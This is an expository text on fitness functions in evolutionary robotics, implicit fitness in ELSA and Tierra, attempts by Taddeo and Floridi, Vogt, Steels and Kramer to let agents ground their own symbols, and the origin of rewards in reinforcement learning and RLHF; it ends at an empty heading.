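Floreano and Urzelai compare fitness functions on three scales, which together they call Fitness Space. One scale runs from functional to behavioural. A functional measure is based on how the controller works, such as how fast the signals to a robot's legs oscillate, and a behavioural measure is based on the effect, such as how far the robot walks. If a wheeled robot begins to veer because one wheel has worn down, a purely functional score won't reflect the problem. Nelson and colleagues use "behavioural" in nearly the opposite sense, for the details of how a robot acts rather than what it achieves.

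Another scale, from external to internal, describes whether the robot itself could measure the quantity on which its fitness was based. Floreano and Urzelai call their lamp experiment internal because a sensor under the robot detected the grey area. But the sensor's reading went only to a separate computer, not to the robot's controller, so the robot could not use it.

The remaining scale runs from explicit to implicit, and concerns how many constraints a person imposes on selection. Floreano and Urzelai suggest counting the components of the formula as an approximate guide. They imagine two formulas for a walking robot:

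f₁ = 2a + bd

f₂ = c + d

Here *a* rewards a chosen rhythm in the legs, *b* is the distance covered, *c* is the activity of the motors, and *d* is high when the robot's belly is off the floor. The formula *f*₁ is more explicit, more external and more functional, and will probably produce an efficient walk if evolution can get started. With *f*₂ the robots may dance on the spot, because the designer has left out knowledge of how to walk and so has lost some control over whether they walk at all.

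Counting components would put "distance travelled" near the implicit end because it is a single component, even though a computer still measures that distance for every robot and ranks the robots by it. So it helps to reserve the term *implicit fitness* for fitness that results from surviving and reproducing in an environment, which Floreano and Urzelai also give as their example of the implicit end. *Explicit fitness* is then fitness that a scoring formula computes.

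In a second experiment with the maze robot's hardware, Floreano and Mondada made fitness partly implicit. They dropped the straightness factor, leaving f = V(1 − s), and gave the robot a simulated battery that ran down unless it returned to a charging area beside a light. The formula had no term for charging, but a robot that ran out of energy stopped moving and gained no more fitness. Robots evolved that returned to the charger before their batteries ran out. The designers also put the charger next to a wall, where s was high, so that a robot couldn't score well by staying there.

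### Local selection step by step

Menczer (1998), in *Life-like agents*, studied how agents can internalize local cues for learning and evolution. His evolutionary local selection algorithm, or ELSA, which Floridi and Taddeo later used in their own theory of meaning, does without a ranking altogether. Each agent has a store of energy and goes through the same cycle:

1. It senses its immediate surroundings and acts.
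2. It gains the energy that this action yields there, as far as its local niche can supply it.
3. It pays an energy cost.
4. If its energy is above a fixed threshold, it makes a mutated copy of itself and shares its energy with the copy.
5. If its energy has run out, it dies.

The algorithm compares an agent's energy only with the threshold, never with another agent's. Agents affect each other by eating from the same supply.

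Suppose the robots in the room with the lamp run on light. The lit half provides 4 units of energy per step, divided equally among the robots there, and the dark half provides none. Every step uses 1 unit of a robot's energy, and a robot reproduces when its energy rises above 9. Two robots start in the dark with 4 units each. One, the seeker, moves when it is in the dark and stays when it is in the light. The other, the sitter, never moves. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose no mutation changes these rules.

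| Step | Seeker and its descendants | Sitter |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 10, which splits into 5 and 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6, 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 7, 7 | 0, dies |
| 5 | 8, 8 | |
| 6 | 9, 9 | |
| 7 | 10, 10, which split into 5, 5, 5 and 5 | |
| 8 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | |

At step 8 the four robots each receive 1 unit of energy and use 1, so the population stops growing. Its size equals the energy supply divided by the energy each robot uses per step, and nobody chose it directly.

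The controller that always moves scored 50 out of 100 under the explicit formula, whatever the other robots did. In an empty room with this energy supply, it gains 3 units on each visit to the light and loses 1 on each visit to the dark, so it can reproduce. If it starts in the dark with 5 units after the four seekers have settled in, it gets only 0.8 units on each visit to the light, which is less than the step uses, and it dies on its ninth step. Whether the behaviour succeeds depends on which other robots are present, and a fixed score for the behaviour alone can't reflect that.

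### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray took the idea further with Tierra, a simulated world inhabited by computer programs that copy themselves. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* compares processor time to energy and memory to material. The first version was small, with memory for 60,000 instructions, according to Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), in a University of Delaware magazine.

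Ray put a self-copying program into this memory and let random errors change the contents. The operating system gave each program some processor time and deleted old or faulty programs when the memory filled up. The programs had no task and no score. Programs that copied themselves faster or stayed in memory longer left more copies.

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray's original account of Tierra, reports that parasitism emerged spontaneously from the simple ancestor. A parasite in Tierra lacks the instructions for copying and runs those of a neighbouring program instead. It is shorter, so it takes less time to copy, but it can't reproduce without hosts nearby. Hosts that resisted the parasites then spread. Ray had not written a rule that rewarded programs for exploiting their neighbours, and such a rule would have had nothing to apply to before there were neighbours to exploit.

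Ray's decisions still affected which programs spread. If every program gets the same amount of processor time, a program half as long can make about twice as many copies. This advantage would disappear if the operating system allocated time in proportion to length. So a rule for sharing a computer's time can favour short programs as effectively as a formula that gives points for brevity.

### Who wrote the energy table

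The same is true of ELSA. If the designer of the light-powered robots swaps the two entries in the energy table, so that darkness provides 4 units and light provides none, the sitter founds the population and the seeker starves. This is like changing r = 1 to r = −1 in the reward function. The designer decides which kind of agent survives by deciding which actions provide energy, even without ranking the agents.

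Nelson and colleagues make this criticism of artificial life in general. They say that measures of survival such as gathering food or energy icons are "essentially objective functions", because these measures have little to do with how the simulated agents or their world work. An engineer who wanted agents to find certain web pages could give them energy for each page found, which would amount to applying a scoring formula one page at a time.

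Designers can also steer evolution through the environment, without changing the rules of reproduction. Baptista built simulations that did not hard-code the conditions for reproducing, and found that agents evolved more complex behaviour in more complex environments. His thesis abstract describes this as providing evolutionary pressure by modelling the environment.

A defender of implicit fitness can reply that every organism lives in an environment it did not choose. Sunlight feeds grass but not foxes. If a change in chemistry made sunlight useless to plants, different plants would survive, just as different robots survive when the designer edits the table. This reply seems right, at least in showing that dependence on a given environment can't be enough to make an agent's standard borrowed. Otherwise every living thing would have a borrowed standard.

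But the energy table differs from the sun in that a designer can choose its entries for the behaviour they will produce, as the engineer does with the web pages, whereas nobody picked the chemistry of sunlight to get grass. This counts less against a use of ELSA if someone filled in the table at random, with no behaviour in mind.

The other difference is how energy is connected to the agent. In ELSA, energy is a number, and an agent dies at zero because a line of the program removes it. If someone deleted that line, the agent would carry on just as well at minus 50. A bacterium uses energy to maintain itself, so it falls apart without it. ELSA agents don't maintain themselves in this way, though whether doing so gives a system norms of its own is a further question.

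Tierra is somewhere in between. A program that gets no processor time doesn't run, so processor time is a real need in a way that an energy icon isn't, although Ray's operating system also deletes programs that could have gone on running. Using real robots doesn't by itself make energy a real need. In 2002 Richard Watson and colleagues let eight robots evolve together without generations or a central ranking, but each robot's energy was still just a stored number, which went up when the robot reached a light and down when it broadcast its genes to the others.

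Selection by physical survival would require robots to actually stop working. Nelson and colleagues calculate that a population of 50, with half failing in each of 100 generations, would use up 2,500 robots. They regard simulation as the only alternative for now, and want survival to follow from the simulated physics rather than from a separate rule.

Roli and Kauffman (2020), in *Emergence of Organisms*, think this would still not be enough. They point out that robot designers prescribe the sensors and actuators as well as the evaluation function, while the evolution of life "predefines none of these". For example, a designer who wants a robot to sweep floors will not add a thermometer. They also argue that nothing truly new can happen in a simulator because it specifies every property of every object, so one could in principle list all of an object's uses, which nobody could do for a real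 screwdriver.

This last argument may show less than they want. The rules of chess determine which games are possible, but the people who settled the rules did not choose the moves in any particular game. Similarly, Tierra's instructions made parasites possible, but Ray did not decide that there should be any. With implicit fitness, no person ranks the agents, and some consequences come from the other agents instead of from the designer's table, but the designer still sets the rules for earning, spending and dying.

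### An agent's own estimate of its fitness

An ELSA agent may reproduce very successfully without containing anything that represents its success. In *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, van Hateren (2015) argues that living things do contain something like such a representation, and that meaning comes from it. He distinguishes an organism's true fitness, its expected rate of reproduction at each moment, from an estimate of that rate produced inside the organism. The estimate can be spread over many processes in the body and need not be a single quantity in one place.

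The estimate controls how much the organism changes, through mutation or learning. The variation is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the estimate, so if the estimate falls from 2 to 0.5, the variation quadruples. An organism that is doing well changes little, while one in trouble tries random changes, most of which will make things worse.

This can help because population growth compounds over generations. Suppose 100 agents each leave half an offspring on average. If they don't change, there will be 50 after one generation, 25 after two, and about 6 after four. Now suppose they change at random, and 90 leave no offspring while the other ten find a form that doubles in number every generation. There will be only 20 after one generation, but 160 after four. The successful agents change less once their estimates rise, so they keep the form they have found.

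Van Hateren claims that the estimate is *about* true fitness, because lineages whose estimates had no connection to it would have lost out to others. The parts of the estimate are then about the things that affect fitness. For instance, an agent could combine several signs of trouble into a state that stands for danger. Such a state can be wrong if it includes a sign unrelated to danger.

Van Hateren's simulations, reported elsewhere, show that the mechanism helps agents adapt. They don't show that the estimate means anything to the agent, and a critic could say that it only correlates with fitness, as a fuel gauge does with fuel. He answers that the agent builds the estimate itself, in a way that evolution and learning can revise, so the link to fitness is looser than an ordinary causal connection. That distinguishes the estimate from a fuel gauge, but one could still ask why a looser connection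 should be more meaningful.

If he is right, though, the designer's energy table is less of a problem than it seemed. An agent's estimate could be about its chances in a simulated world even though someone else wrote that world's rules. Similarly, people's thoughts about money are their own even though other people invented it.

Van Hateren himself is stricter about robots. He says that when an experimenter decides that faster robots will have more offspring, the robots' goals remain "parasitic on human goals", because they have no estimate of their own that guides how they change. Giving them an estimate of their speed wouldn't solve the problem, since speed may have little to do with reproduction once they reproduce by themselves. If the robots could revise the estimate, it would gradually track reproduction instead. But machines that pursued their own reproduction could multiply like a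 plague and compete with people for resources, which he considers a compelling reason not to build them.

He mentions animal husbandry as a case where people do control reproduction. A farmer decides which cows breed, much as the experimenter does with the robots, but that doesn't make a cow's fear of dogs the farmer's. On van Hateren's theory, the cow differs from the robots because she has an internal estimate, which her ancestors evolved before anyone farmed them.

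## Two attempts to let agents ground their own symbols

Taddeo and Floridi (2007) proposed their own solution to the symbol grounding problem in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, two years after reviewing other people's attempts. They call it praxical, from "praxis", because an agent gets its first meanings from its own actions. The solution has to meet their Z condition, which requires that nobody build meanings into the agent or supply them from outside. Roboticists in Brussels and Paris were working on another approach, in which robots make up words while playing naming games with each other. Neither approach uses a teacher who knows the right names, but both still need something that makes one use of a symbol better than another.

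### The two-machine agent

The praxical agent consists of two connected machines. Machine 1 deals with the world by moving, sensing and avoiding obstacles. Whatever it does puts it in some internal state S, so the state is a function of the interaction e between the agent and its environment:

S = f(e)

Machine 2 has no direct contact with the world. It receives Machine 1's states, distinguishes them less finely than Machine 1 does, and attaches a symbol to each one from a stock of symbols that mean nothing at the start. The symbol is therefore a function of a function:

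Sym = g(S) = g(f(e))

Their example is a robot called FOTOC, which drives around a laboratory and can turn left by 15° or 30°. If Machine 1 registers the direction of a turn but not its angle, both turns put it in the same state. Machine 2 may be coarser still, distinguishing turning from going straight but not left from right.

| What FOTOC does | State of Machine 1 | Symbol from Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
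| Turns left by 15° | LEFT | Sym1 |
| Turns left by 30° | LEFT | Sym1 |
| Turns right | RIGHT | Sym1 |
| Keeps its direction | STRAIGHT | Sym2 |

An observer would translate Sym1 as "turning". Taddeo and Floridi stress that neither machine had to judge that the turns were alike. The hardware can't distinguish between them, just as a bathroom scale that shows whole kilograms gives the same reading for 70.1 and 70.3.

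Machine 2 also follows two rules. The storing rule records each pairing of a state with a symbol. The performing rule makes the machine check this record whenever a state arrives. If the record contains that state, or one the machine can't distinguish from it, the machine reuses the old symbol. Otherwise it draws a new symbol, which it never draws again. So if FOTOC's first left turn yields Sym1, every later left turn will too.

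### Meaning from the action and not its purpose

In this theory, called action-based semantics, the meaning of Sym1 is the internal state that goes with it and, through that state, the action of turning. FOTOC enters the same state whether it turns to avoid a desk, at random, or by mistake, so the symbol gets the same meaning each time.

Taddeo and Floridi leave purposes out because a purpose needs a source. If Sym1 meant "avoiding a desk", someone or something must have made avoiding desks a goal. Their earlier review had rejected Ron Sun's system CLARION because its programmer made decisions of that sort. A turn can put a machine in some state without anyone deciding what the turn is for.

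They also want to distinguish their theory from the later Wittgenstein's view that a word's meaning is its use. When a bricklayer calls "slab" and a co-worker brings him one, the word works because the two already share a language. In the praxical theory, the first meanings arise in a single agent before it has agreed on anything with other agents.

Changing the designer's choices while keeping the world the same gives a favourable result for FOTOC, because a programmer who told it to bump into desks instead of avoiding them would not change which state a left turn produces. The groupings do depend on the hardware, since finer sensing in both machines could have given the 15° and 30° turns different symbols, but the Z condition explicitly allows an agent to have sensors and procedures.

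It is less clear that such a state is a meaning at all. A lift has one state when it is moving and another when it is still, and its panel may light a different lamp for each, but few people would say the lamps mean anything to the lift.

### Learning to use symbols consistently

A critic could say that an agent following the performing rule must already know how to use its symbols correctly, because it uses them consistently. Taddeo and Floridi therefore imagine a first generation of agents without this rule. In these agents, Machine 2 picks a symbol afresh each time, so it may give LEFT different symbols on different occasions or give several states the same symbol.

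They make the pairings stable with Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection when the things it connects are active together. Suppose Machine 2 has three symbols with equal weights for LEFT, chooses among them in proportion to their weights, and doubles a symbol's weight each time it uses it. After the first use, the chance of choosing the same symbol again rises from one third to one half. If the machine does choose it again, the chance rises to two thirds, and after a third use to four fifths. Without anyone having to choose which, one symbol will soon be used almost every time.

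The same process runs separately for STRAIGHT, though, and nothing in it prevents both states from settling on the same symbol. There is a one in three chance that they will. If they do, FOTOC will have one stable symbol for both turning and not turning. So stability isn't enough, and something has to make some pairings better than others.

Taddeo and Floridi describe algorithms based on Hebb's rule as a form of reinforced learning, guided by a signal that reflects how efficient the pairings are, as shown by feedback from the environment. But plain Hebbian learning has no such signal. Adding one makes it a three-factor rule and raises the question of who decided what the signal rewards.

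Taddeo and Floridi consider this objection themselves, asking whether Hebb's rule might push agents from outside toward rewarding behaviour. They answer it with Menczer's algorithm ELSA, in which agents reproduce or die according to the energy they gather locally and no central program ranks them. They imagine niches where the way energy is given out favours some version of Hebb's rule, so that agents following the rule do better and have more offspring. Since no programmer or trainer supervises these agents, Taddeo and Floridi conclude that they comply with the Z condition and "just adapt to whatever bias is present in their environment."

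### Who set the niches

In a simulation, the programmer sets the energy in the niches. To reward agents for following Hebb's rule, her program would have to check how they pair states with symbols and give them energy for stable pairings. This is a scoring formula applied one niche at a time. The 2005 review objected to Sun's use of artificial evolution because the programmer was aiming at the result. That objection applies equally to an energy table that favours Hebb's rule.

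The energy table doesn't need to include symbols if stable pairings help agents survive in some other way. Taddeo and Floridi sketch a world like this, with three kinds of predator, where agents can hide or open their mouths to feed. One agent communicates a symbol and another responds to it. Agents that hide or feed when they should are more likely to survive, and a Hebb-like rule strengthens the link between the symbol they received and the state that went with their action. The programmer put the predators there but didn't write a term that rewards consistency.

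But they insist that an agent grounds its symbols before it starts to communicate, because otherwise its meanings would come from the community, as they do for Wittgenstein. So the advantages of communication can't explain how an agent's first, private symbols became stable. If the agent doesn't use a private symbol for anything, natural selection would not favour a stable one over an unstable one. The symbol could have some private use, such as planning a route, but they don't describe one.

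### A dilemma about goals

Müller argues that the praxical theory faces a dilemma. Without goals, an agent isn't trying to do anything, so nothing it does can count as success. FOTOC is then like a sunflower, Taddeo and Floridi's own example of something that follows the sun without any semantic resources. But if FOTOC does have goals, something built in or supplied from outside marks certain results as successes. Taddeo and Floridi made this complaint about the robots Kismet and ROS. Müller agrees that it violates the Z condition, and concludes that their own agent violates it as well.

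Müller also asks what would make the pairing of a state and an arbitrary token a *symbol*. A symbol can be used rightly or wrongly, and he doesn't see where this distinction comes from in the two-machine agent. In Floridi's 2011 book, which restates the theory, the agent's states start out as "proto-meanings", and Müller objects that they later become meanings without further explanation.

The philosopher Krystyna Bielecka developed a similar criticism in 2015, arguing that the agent's symbols cannot misrepresent anything. Suppose FOTOC's wheels slip on a wet floor, so that it goes straight while its motors perform a left turn. Machine 1 enters LEFT and Machine 2 produces Sym1. If Sym1 means an internal state, it is correct because the robot is in that state, even though we would like to say that the robot wrongly represents itself as turning. If Sym1 instead means the action that caused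 the state, it is still correct, because it then covers slipping as well as turning.

Bielecka concluded that the symbols are useless to the agent, and that the theory gives the agent no reason to ground them. This seems right about FOTOC. Taddeo and Floridi say that the upper level of this type of architecture can affect what the lower level does, but they never describe FOTOC driving differently because of a symbol. Bielecka also considered their notion of action defective and the link between symbols and states too loose. Like Müller, she thought the theory fails its own condition, but she still called it one of the best-developed attempts at a solution.

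Taddeo and Floridi's best reply starts from how little they claim. They say they are describing one possible way for agents to learn the performing rule, which need not be practical for engineers or true of animals. They need only a possible world that favours consistent agents without anyone having arranged it, and they point out that living things already share some basic biases. They could add that an energy table that favours consistency contains no meanings. It gives an agent a reason to stick to one symbol for turning, but doesn't determine which symbol. Müller himself holds that plants have goals without having a semantics, so an agent could have a goal without anyone having given it meanings.

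If this reply works, it also defends other researchers' systems, since CLARION's rewards don't contain any meanings in this sense either, and the coordinate system that ROS uses contains even less. Either goals and biases are semantic resources, and the two-machine agent fails along with the systems in the 2005 review, or they aren't, and some of those systems should be reconsidered. The reply also doesn't address Bielecka's point about error.

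### A guessing game between two robots

The agents in the predator scenario learn each other's symbols through a guessing game, a technique for studying how robots could arrive at a shared vocabulary. Vogt (2001), in *Symbol grounding in communicative mobile robots*, had two small LEGO robots play it. Their environment contained four lights at different heights, and each robot had four light sensors at the same four heights. The robots started without any words or categories. A game goes like this:

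1. Both robots turn on the spot and record what their sensors detect. They are in different places, so their readings differ.
2. Each robot divides its recording into segments, one for each light it detected. It then divides the four peak readings in a segment by the highest of them. For example, 50, 200, 40 and 10 become 0.25, 1, 0.2 and 0.05. If the light were further away and all the readings were half as high, the result would be the same.
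3. One robot, the speaker, picks a light at random and looks for a category that fits this light and none of the others. If it can't find one, it adds new categories to its memory and the game fails.
4. The speaker says the word that it associates most strongly with the category. If it has no word, it may make one up from random syllables.
5. The other robot, the hearer, looks for a light that fits its own understanding of the word. If the word is new, it associates the word with a light that it picks at random.
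6. Both robots receive feedback about whether they meant the same light, and adjust their associations.

Each association has a strength σ (sigma). After a success, the robots change the strength of the association they used to ησ + (1 − η), and after a mismatch they change it to ησ, where η is a constant between 0 and 1. If η is 0.9, a strength of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a success or falls to 0.45 after a mismatch. A success also weakens competing associations, such as other words for the same category. The robots therefore use a successful word more often, which makes it more likely to succeed the next time.

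Vogt recorded the robots' sensor data in 1,000 situations and used it on a computer for ten runs of 10,000 games each. Choosing lights at random would have succeeded in 23.5 percent of games. The robots sometimes missed a light that the other one saw, which limited the success rate to about 79.5 percent. By the end, their success rate was close to this limit, at just under 80 percent. They used 16 words successfully, of which at most seven were common, and a common word such as "tyfo" nearly always named the same light.

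The robots needed about 1,000 games to get good at this. Vogt compares them with a student robot in an experiment by Billard and Hayes. The student learned from a teacher with a ready-made vocabulary and needed only about 70 examples. Learning without a teacher is therefore possible, but slower.

He concludes that the robots solved the symbol grounding problem in this setting. His definition of a symbol makes that easier to claim, because he treats a symbol as a relation between a word, a category and a thing, which is grounded by definition. *The physical symbol grounding problem* (2002) similarly defines a symbol as a coupling between an agent's sensorimotor activity and its environment. In the 2001 experiment, the robots complete such a relation whenever a game succeeds, so his conclusion depends heavily on what makes a game a success.

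### What makes a game a success

Vogt's robots could not find this out for themselves. Earlier attempts at physical feedback had failed, so in this experiment the program compared the two robots' processed readings and gave both the result. The comparison works because each light is level with one of the sensors, and that sensor's value is 1 for both robots. Vogt acknowledges that the problem remains unsolved. Nobody tells the robots what to call a light, but their feedback comes from an observer with access to both of their memories.

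Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what’s next?*, describes a later experiment in which the robots did better. Humanoid robots walk up to a table with colour samples on it. One robot, the speaker, picks a sample and names its colour. Another, the hearer, guesses which sample the speaker meant and points to it. The game succeeds if the speaker agrees, so one of the players decides the outcome.

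In a population of 20 agents, success rose to almost total. Agents that only practised telling colours apart, without talking about them, also learned to do so, but their categories varied much more from one agent to another. So the conversations affected how the agents divided up the colours, not just what they called them.

Steels claims, based on such experiments, that the symbol grounding problem is solved. In his view, earlier robots had not solved it. Shakey, a robot from around 1970, could obey a command to approach a big pyramid, but its programmers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" should mean. Steels also rejects supervised learning as a solution, because people choose the examples and supply the words. In the colour game, the agents create their own categories and make up words such as "wabado" and "bolima". He regards their growing success at the game as the objective test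 of his claim.

Müller asks who it is a success *for*. Somebody outside the system decided that the robots should communicate, and the programmers gave them the settings they needed to do so. After Steels presented this work at a workshop, the neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller similarly asked what the agents gain by aligning their use of words. Steels replied that communication would otherwise fail. But the only consequence of failure for these robots is lower scores for their words and categories. In Harnad's mushroom example, by contrast, someone who mistakes a toadstool for an edible mushroom gets sick.

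The difference between two shades of blue matters to Steels's robots only because their program has them play the game. This is awkward for Steels, who says that something is meaningful if it matters in some way, for instance for survival or for keeping a job, and that meaning can emerge only when an agent has a task. The robots' designer supplied their standard of success, as with the light-seeking robot. If a programmer reversed the scoring, so that words lost strength when they worked, the robots would abandon their best words and be no worse off.

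Still, this standard leaves much more open than a trainer's labels do. The robots must agree, but what "wabado" means and where blue ends are left to them. The experimenters can influence this through the samples. If they put out only shades of blue, the robots will learn fine distinctions among blues. Steels acknowledges this, although he had criticised supervised learning partly because people select the examples. But choosing what a learner sees doesn't determine what the learner should call it, and children don't choose what they see either.

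Steels takes the symbol grounding problem to be whether robots can establish their own links between words, categories and things, and his experiments are good evidence that they can. But the experiments are not evidence that the words mean anything to the robots, which is what Searle's argument was about, because, as Müller points out, a model of a process does not necessarily produce what the process itself produces.

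Cangelosi, in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, identifies a gap that doesn't depend on this dispute. He thinks researchers most need to study how agents go beyond symbols that point to things and form relations among symbols. Vogt's robots could name a light, for example, but they couldn't combine two names into a third, as Harnad did when he defined a zebra as a horse with stripes.

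### Grounding as optimisation

If an agent needs a standard of success in any case, one could simply write it down. Kramer (2011), in *Machine Symbol Grounding and Optimization*, proposes this. An interface I turns sensor data into symbols, and an algorithm A reasons with them. The best interface is the one that makes the reasoning most successful:

I* = argmax f_A(I)

Here f_A(I) measures how well A does with the symbols that I provides, and argmax selects the interface with the highest value. Kramer assumes that the agent's target is known and that one can measure whether the agent reaches it. He argues that this is compatible with the Z condition, since only feedback on results guides how the agent divides up its data. Taddeo and Floridi would presumably disagree, because they objected to this sort of goal in CLARION.

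He illustrates the idea with a small simulation. A program generates clouds of data points, and the interface groups them into clusters, each of which becomes a symbol. Symbols that appear together yield an "and" statement, and symbols that appear one shortly after another yield an "if, then" statement. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts two settings of the clustering method to make this quantity as low as possible:

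|N_f − N_s| − K

N_f is the number of clusters the interface found, N_s is the real number of symbols, and K is how many of 20 test formulas the system evaluates correctly. K was at least 15 in 83 of 100 runs. Half of the formulas were true and half false, so guessing would get about ten right. But the program tried every way of matching the symbols to the terms in the formulas and kept the best result, so 15 is less impressive than it sounds.

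The first part of the formula gives the system information it could not have obtained from its data. Suppose there are ten real symbols. An interface that finds 12 clusters and gets 16 formulas right scores 2 − 16 = −14, while one that finds ten clusters and gets 15 right scores −15. The lower score wins, so the second interface is chosen even though its symbols are worse for reasoning, because the designer knew how many symbols there should be. The other part of the formula also depends on the designer, because the program checks the system's answers against the formulas that generated the data. An agent on its own would have to check them against what it observed next.

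## Rewards: from the designer's function to measurements of the world

Kramer wrote down a standard of success for symbols and had a program search for the symbols that met it best. Reinforcement learning does the same for behaviour, with a reward as the standard. The light-seeking robot got its reward from one line of code. Today the reward may come from a model of what people like, software that checks a proof, or a heart-rate monitor on somebody's wrist. The last kind measures what actually happened in the world, so some researchers call it "grounded", but somebody still has to decide that the measurement should count as a reward.

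### Where the reward sits in the formal model

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wrote the field's standard textbook, and its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the formal model. One function describes everything the environment does:

p(s′, r | s, a)

This is the probability that the agent receives the reward r and enters the new situation, or state, s′ after taking the action a in the state s.

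When the light-seeking robot moves out of the dark, it reaches the light and receives a reward of +1, so p(light, +1 | dark, move) = 1. If the designer changes the reward to −1, then p(light, −1 | dark, move) = 1. Because p gives a single joint probability for the next state and the reward, this edit counts as a change in the environment's dynamics in the formal model, just as moving the lamp would.

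The textbook has an example in which they are easier to pull apart. A robot collects empty cans in an office. It earns +1 for each can and −3 if its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. Suppose the battery is low, and that a search would find two cans if the battery lasted, which it does 80 percent of the time. Counting only the next step, the expected reward for searching is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1

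If the robot can expect half a can by waiting for people to bring them, searching looks better. But an office manager who is tired of rescuing robots might change the reward for a rescue from −3 to −10, which makes searching worth −0.4, so waiting looks better. We can find out how often the battery fails by running the robot enough times, but we can't learn that way whether a rescue is as bad as losing three cans or ten.

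Sutton and Barto follow the convention that the code that computes a robot's reward is outside the agent, because it defines the agent's task. They draw the agent's boundary at the limit of its control rather than its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still find the task difficult, just as people who understand how a Rubik's cube turns may be unable to solve one. "Outside the agent" therefore means that the agent doesn't decide the reward, but it doesn't specify who does. Elsewhere in the chapter, they address the designer and call the reward signal "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved".

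Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to tell a program what to achieve, not *how* to achieve it. A chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for taking pieces, or it may learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

### Rewards selected for the fitness they produce

The theory of reinforcement learning works the same way wherever the rewards come from, so it leaves their origin unexplained. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) tries to fill this gap, starting with animals. A rat finds food outside its body, but the signal that makes it repeat what it just did comes from its own brain. Because all of an animal's reward signals are internal, we can't learn where its standard for what counts as rewarding came from by looking at where the signals arise. That standard comes from whatever produced the animal's reward system, which is mostly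 evolution.

They therefore treated the reward function as something that is itself open to selection. Let R be a set of candidate reward functions for some agent. The best candidate is

r* = argmax E[F(h)], over all r in R

To evaluate a candidate r, one places the agent in an environment drawn from some range and lets it learn from r for its whole life. This produces a history h, a record of everything that happened to the agent, which the fitness function F scores. E stands for the average over many such lives, and r* is the candidate with the highest average. The agent receives only r, never F.

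In one of their experiments, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. One corner had food and another had water, and their locations varied from life to life. Eating removed the agent's hunger for one step. After drinking, the agent had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. It could not eat while thirsty. Fitness went up by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry, and drinking did not itself add to fitness.

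Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Each life lasted 75,000 steps, and the agent learned by Q-learning. This was the best reward function they found:

| Agent's condition | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
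| Not hungry or thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top two rows matter most. They differ by 0.04, a small penalty for being thirsty. Every reward function that beat the ones based on fitness alone had a penalty of this kind, and performance peaked when the penalty was about 0.04. With a much larger penalty, the agent kept its thirst down but didn't eat often enough.

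An agent rewarded only for eating could in principle learn to drink as well, because drinking makes eating possible. But it would have to discover this through a long series of steps in a short life. The thirst penalty presumably helps by making drinking immediately rewarding. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, describes the subject as the design of rewards for "bounded agents". An agent with unlimited time and computing power would need such help much less.

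A second experiment took this further, and *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes it in more detail. The agent could eat only by opening a closed box and grabbing the food on the next step. In one version the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did could raise its fitness during that time. The best reward function still gave a hungry agent slightly more reward for a half-open box than for a closed one. Agents with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, and were ready when the food arrived. Psychologists would call this intrinsic motivation, which means doing something for its own sake. This differs from intrinsic content, because an agent could be intrinsically motivated to open boxes without its states meaning anything to it.

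These results complicate the textbook's advice about chess. Water is only a means to eating, as taking pieces is a means to winning, yet the agent did better when it was rewarded for not being thirsty. The advice still seems good for a designer who has to guess the size of such a reward, but Singh and colleagues could test thousands of candidates against F.

The search set the thirst penalty at 0.04, a figure that depended on the layout of the grid, the rules about thirst, and how fast the agent learned. So the environment can influence the reward function as well as when the reward arrives. But the researchers wrote F, the measure used to select the reward function, and they decided that a reward could depend on hunger and thirst but not on where the agent was. If F had counted drinks instead of meals, the search would have selected a reward that made the agent drink and probably left it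 hungry. The researchers therefore still supplied the standard for selecting the reward function, whereas no one wrote such a standard for a rat.

### Rewards from people's preferences

Nobody knows how to write a reward function for a helpful answer or a good joke. The developers of language models therefore let people compare answers, and fit a model to their choices. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater reads two answers, a and b, and picks the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts these scores to fit the formula

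P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a rater will prefer a. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. The developers then train the language model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score as the reward.

Suppose 100 people compare two replies to a question about back pain, and 73 of them prefer reply a. A reward difference of 1 between the replies fits this result, whether all 100 people slightly prefer a and vary in their choices from day to day, or 73 are sure that a is right and the other 27 are sure that it is dangerous. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* argues more broadly that RLHF treats preferences, costs and rewards as interchangeable when they are not, and that it adopts reinforcement learning's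 methods without their convergence guarantees.

We can test how much this reward depends on the world by comparing it with the light-seeking robot's reward, which stopped when someone unplugged the lamp. Suppose reply a recommends an exercise that makes people's backs worse. The reply's score stays the same, because the reward model receives only the text. Hiring new raters might not help, since they would also be judging the text. The raters' opinions do come from experience of the world, and some raters may be physiotherapists, but nothing that happens after the advice affects the reward for giving it.

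Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, drew a similar contrast, quoted in Willison (2024). He argued that winning a game is an actual reward, and that it is hard to find an equivalent for open-ended tasks such as summarising an article or telling a joke. He added that no one had yet convincingly used actual rewards at scale to train a language model in an open domain. This last claim soon went out of date for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer.

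### Rewards from a checker

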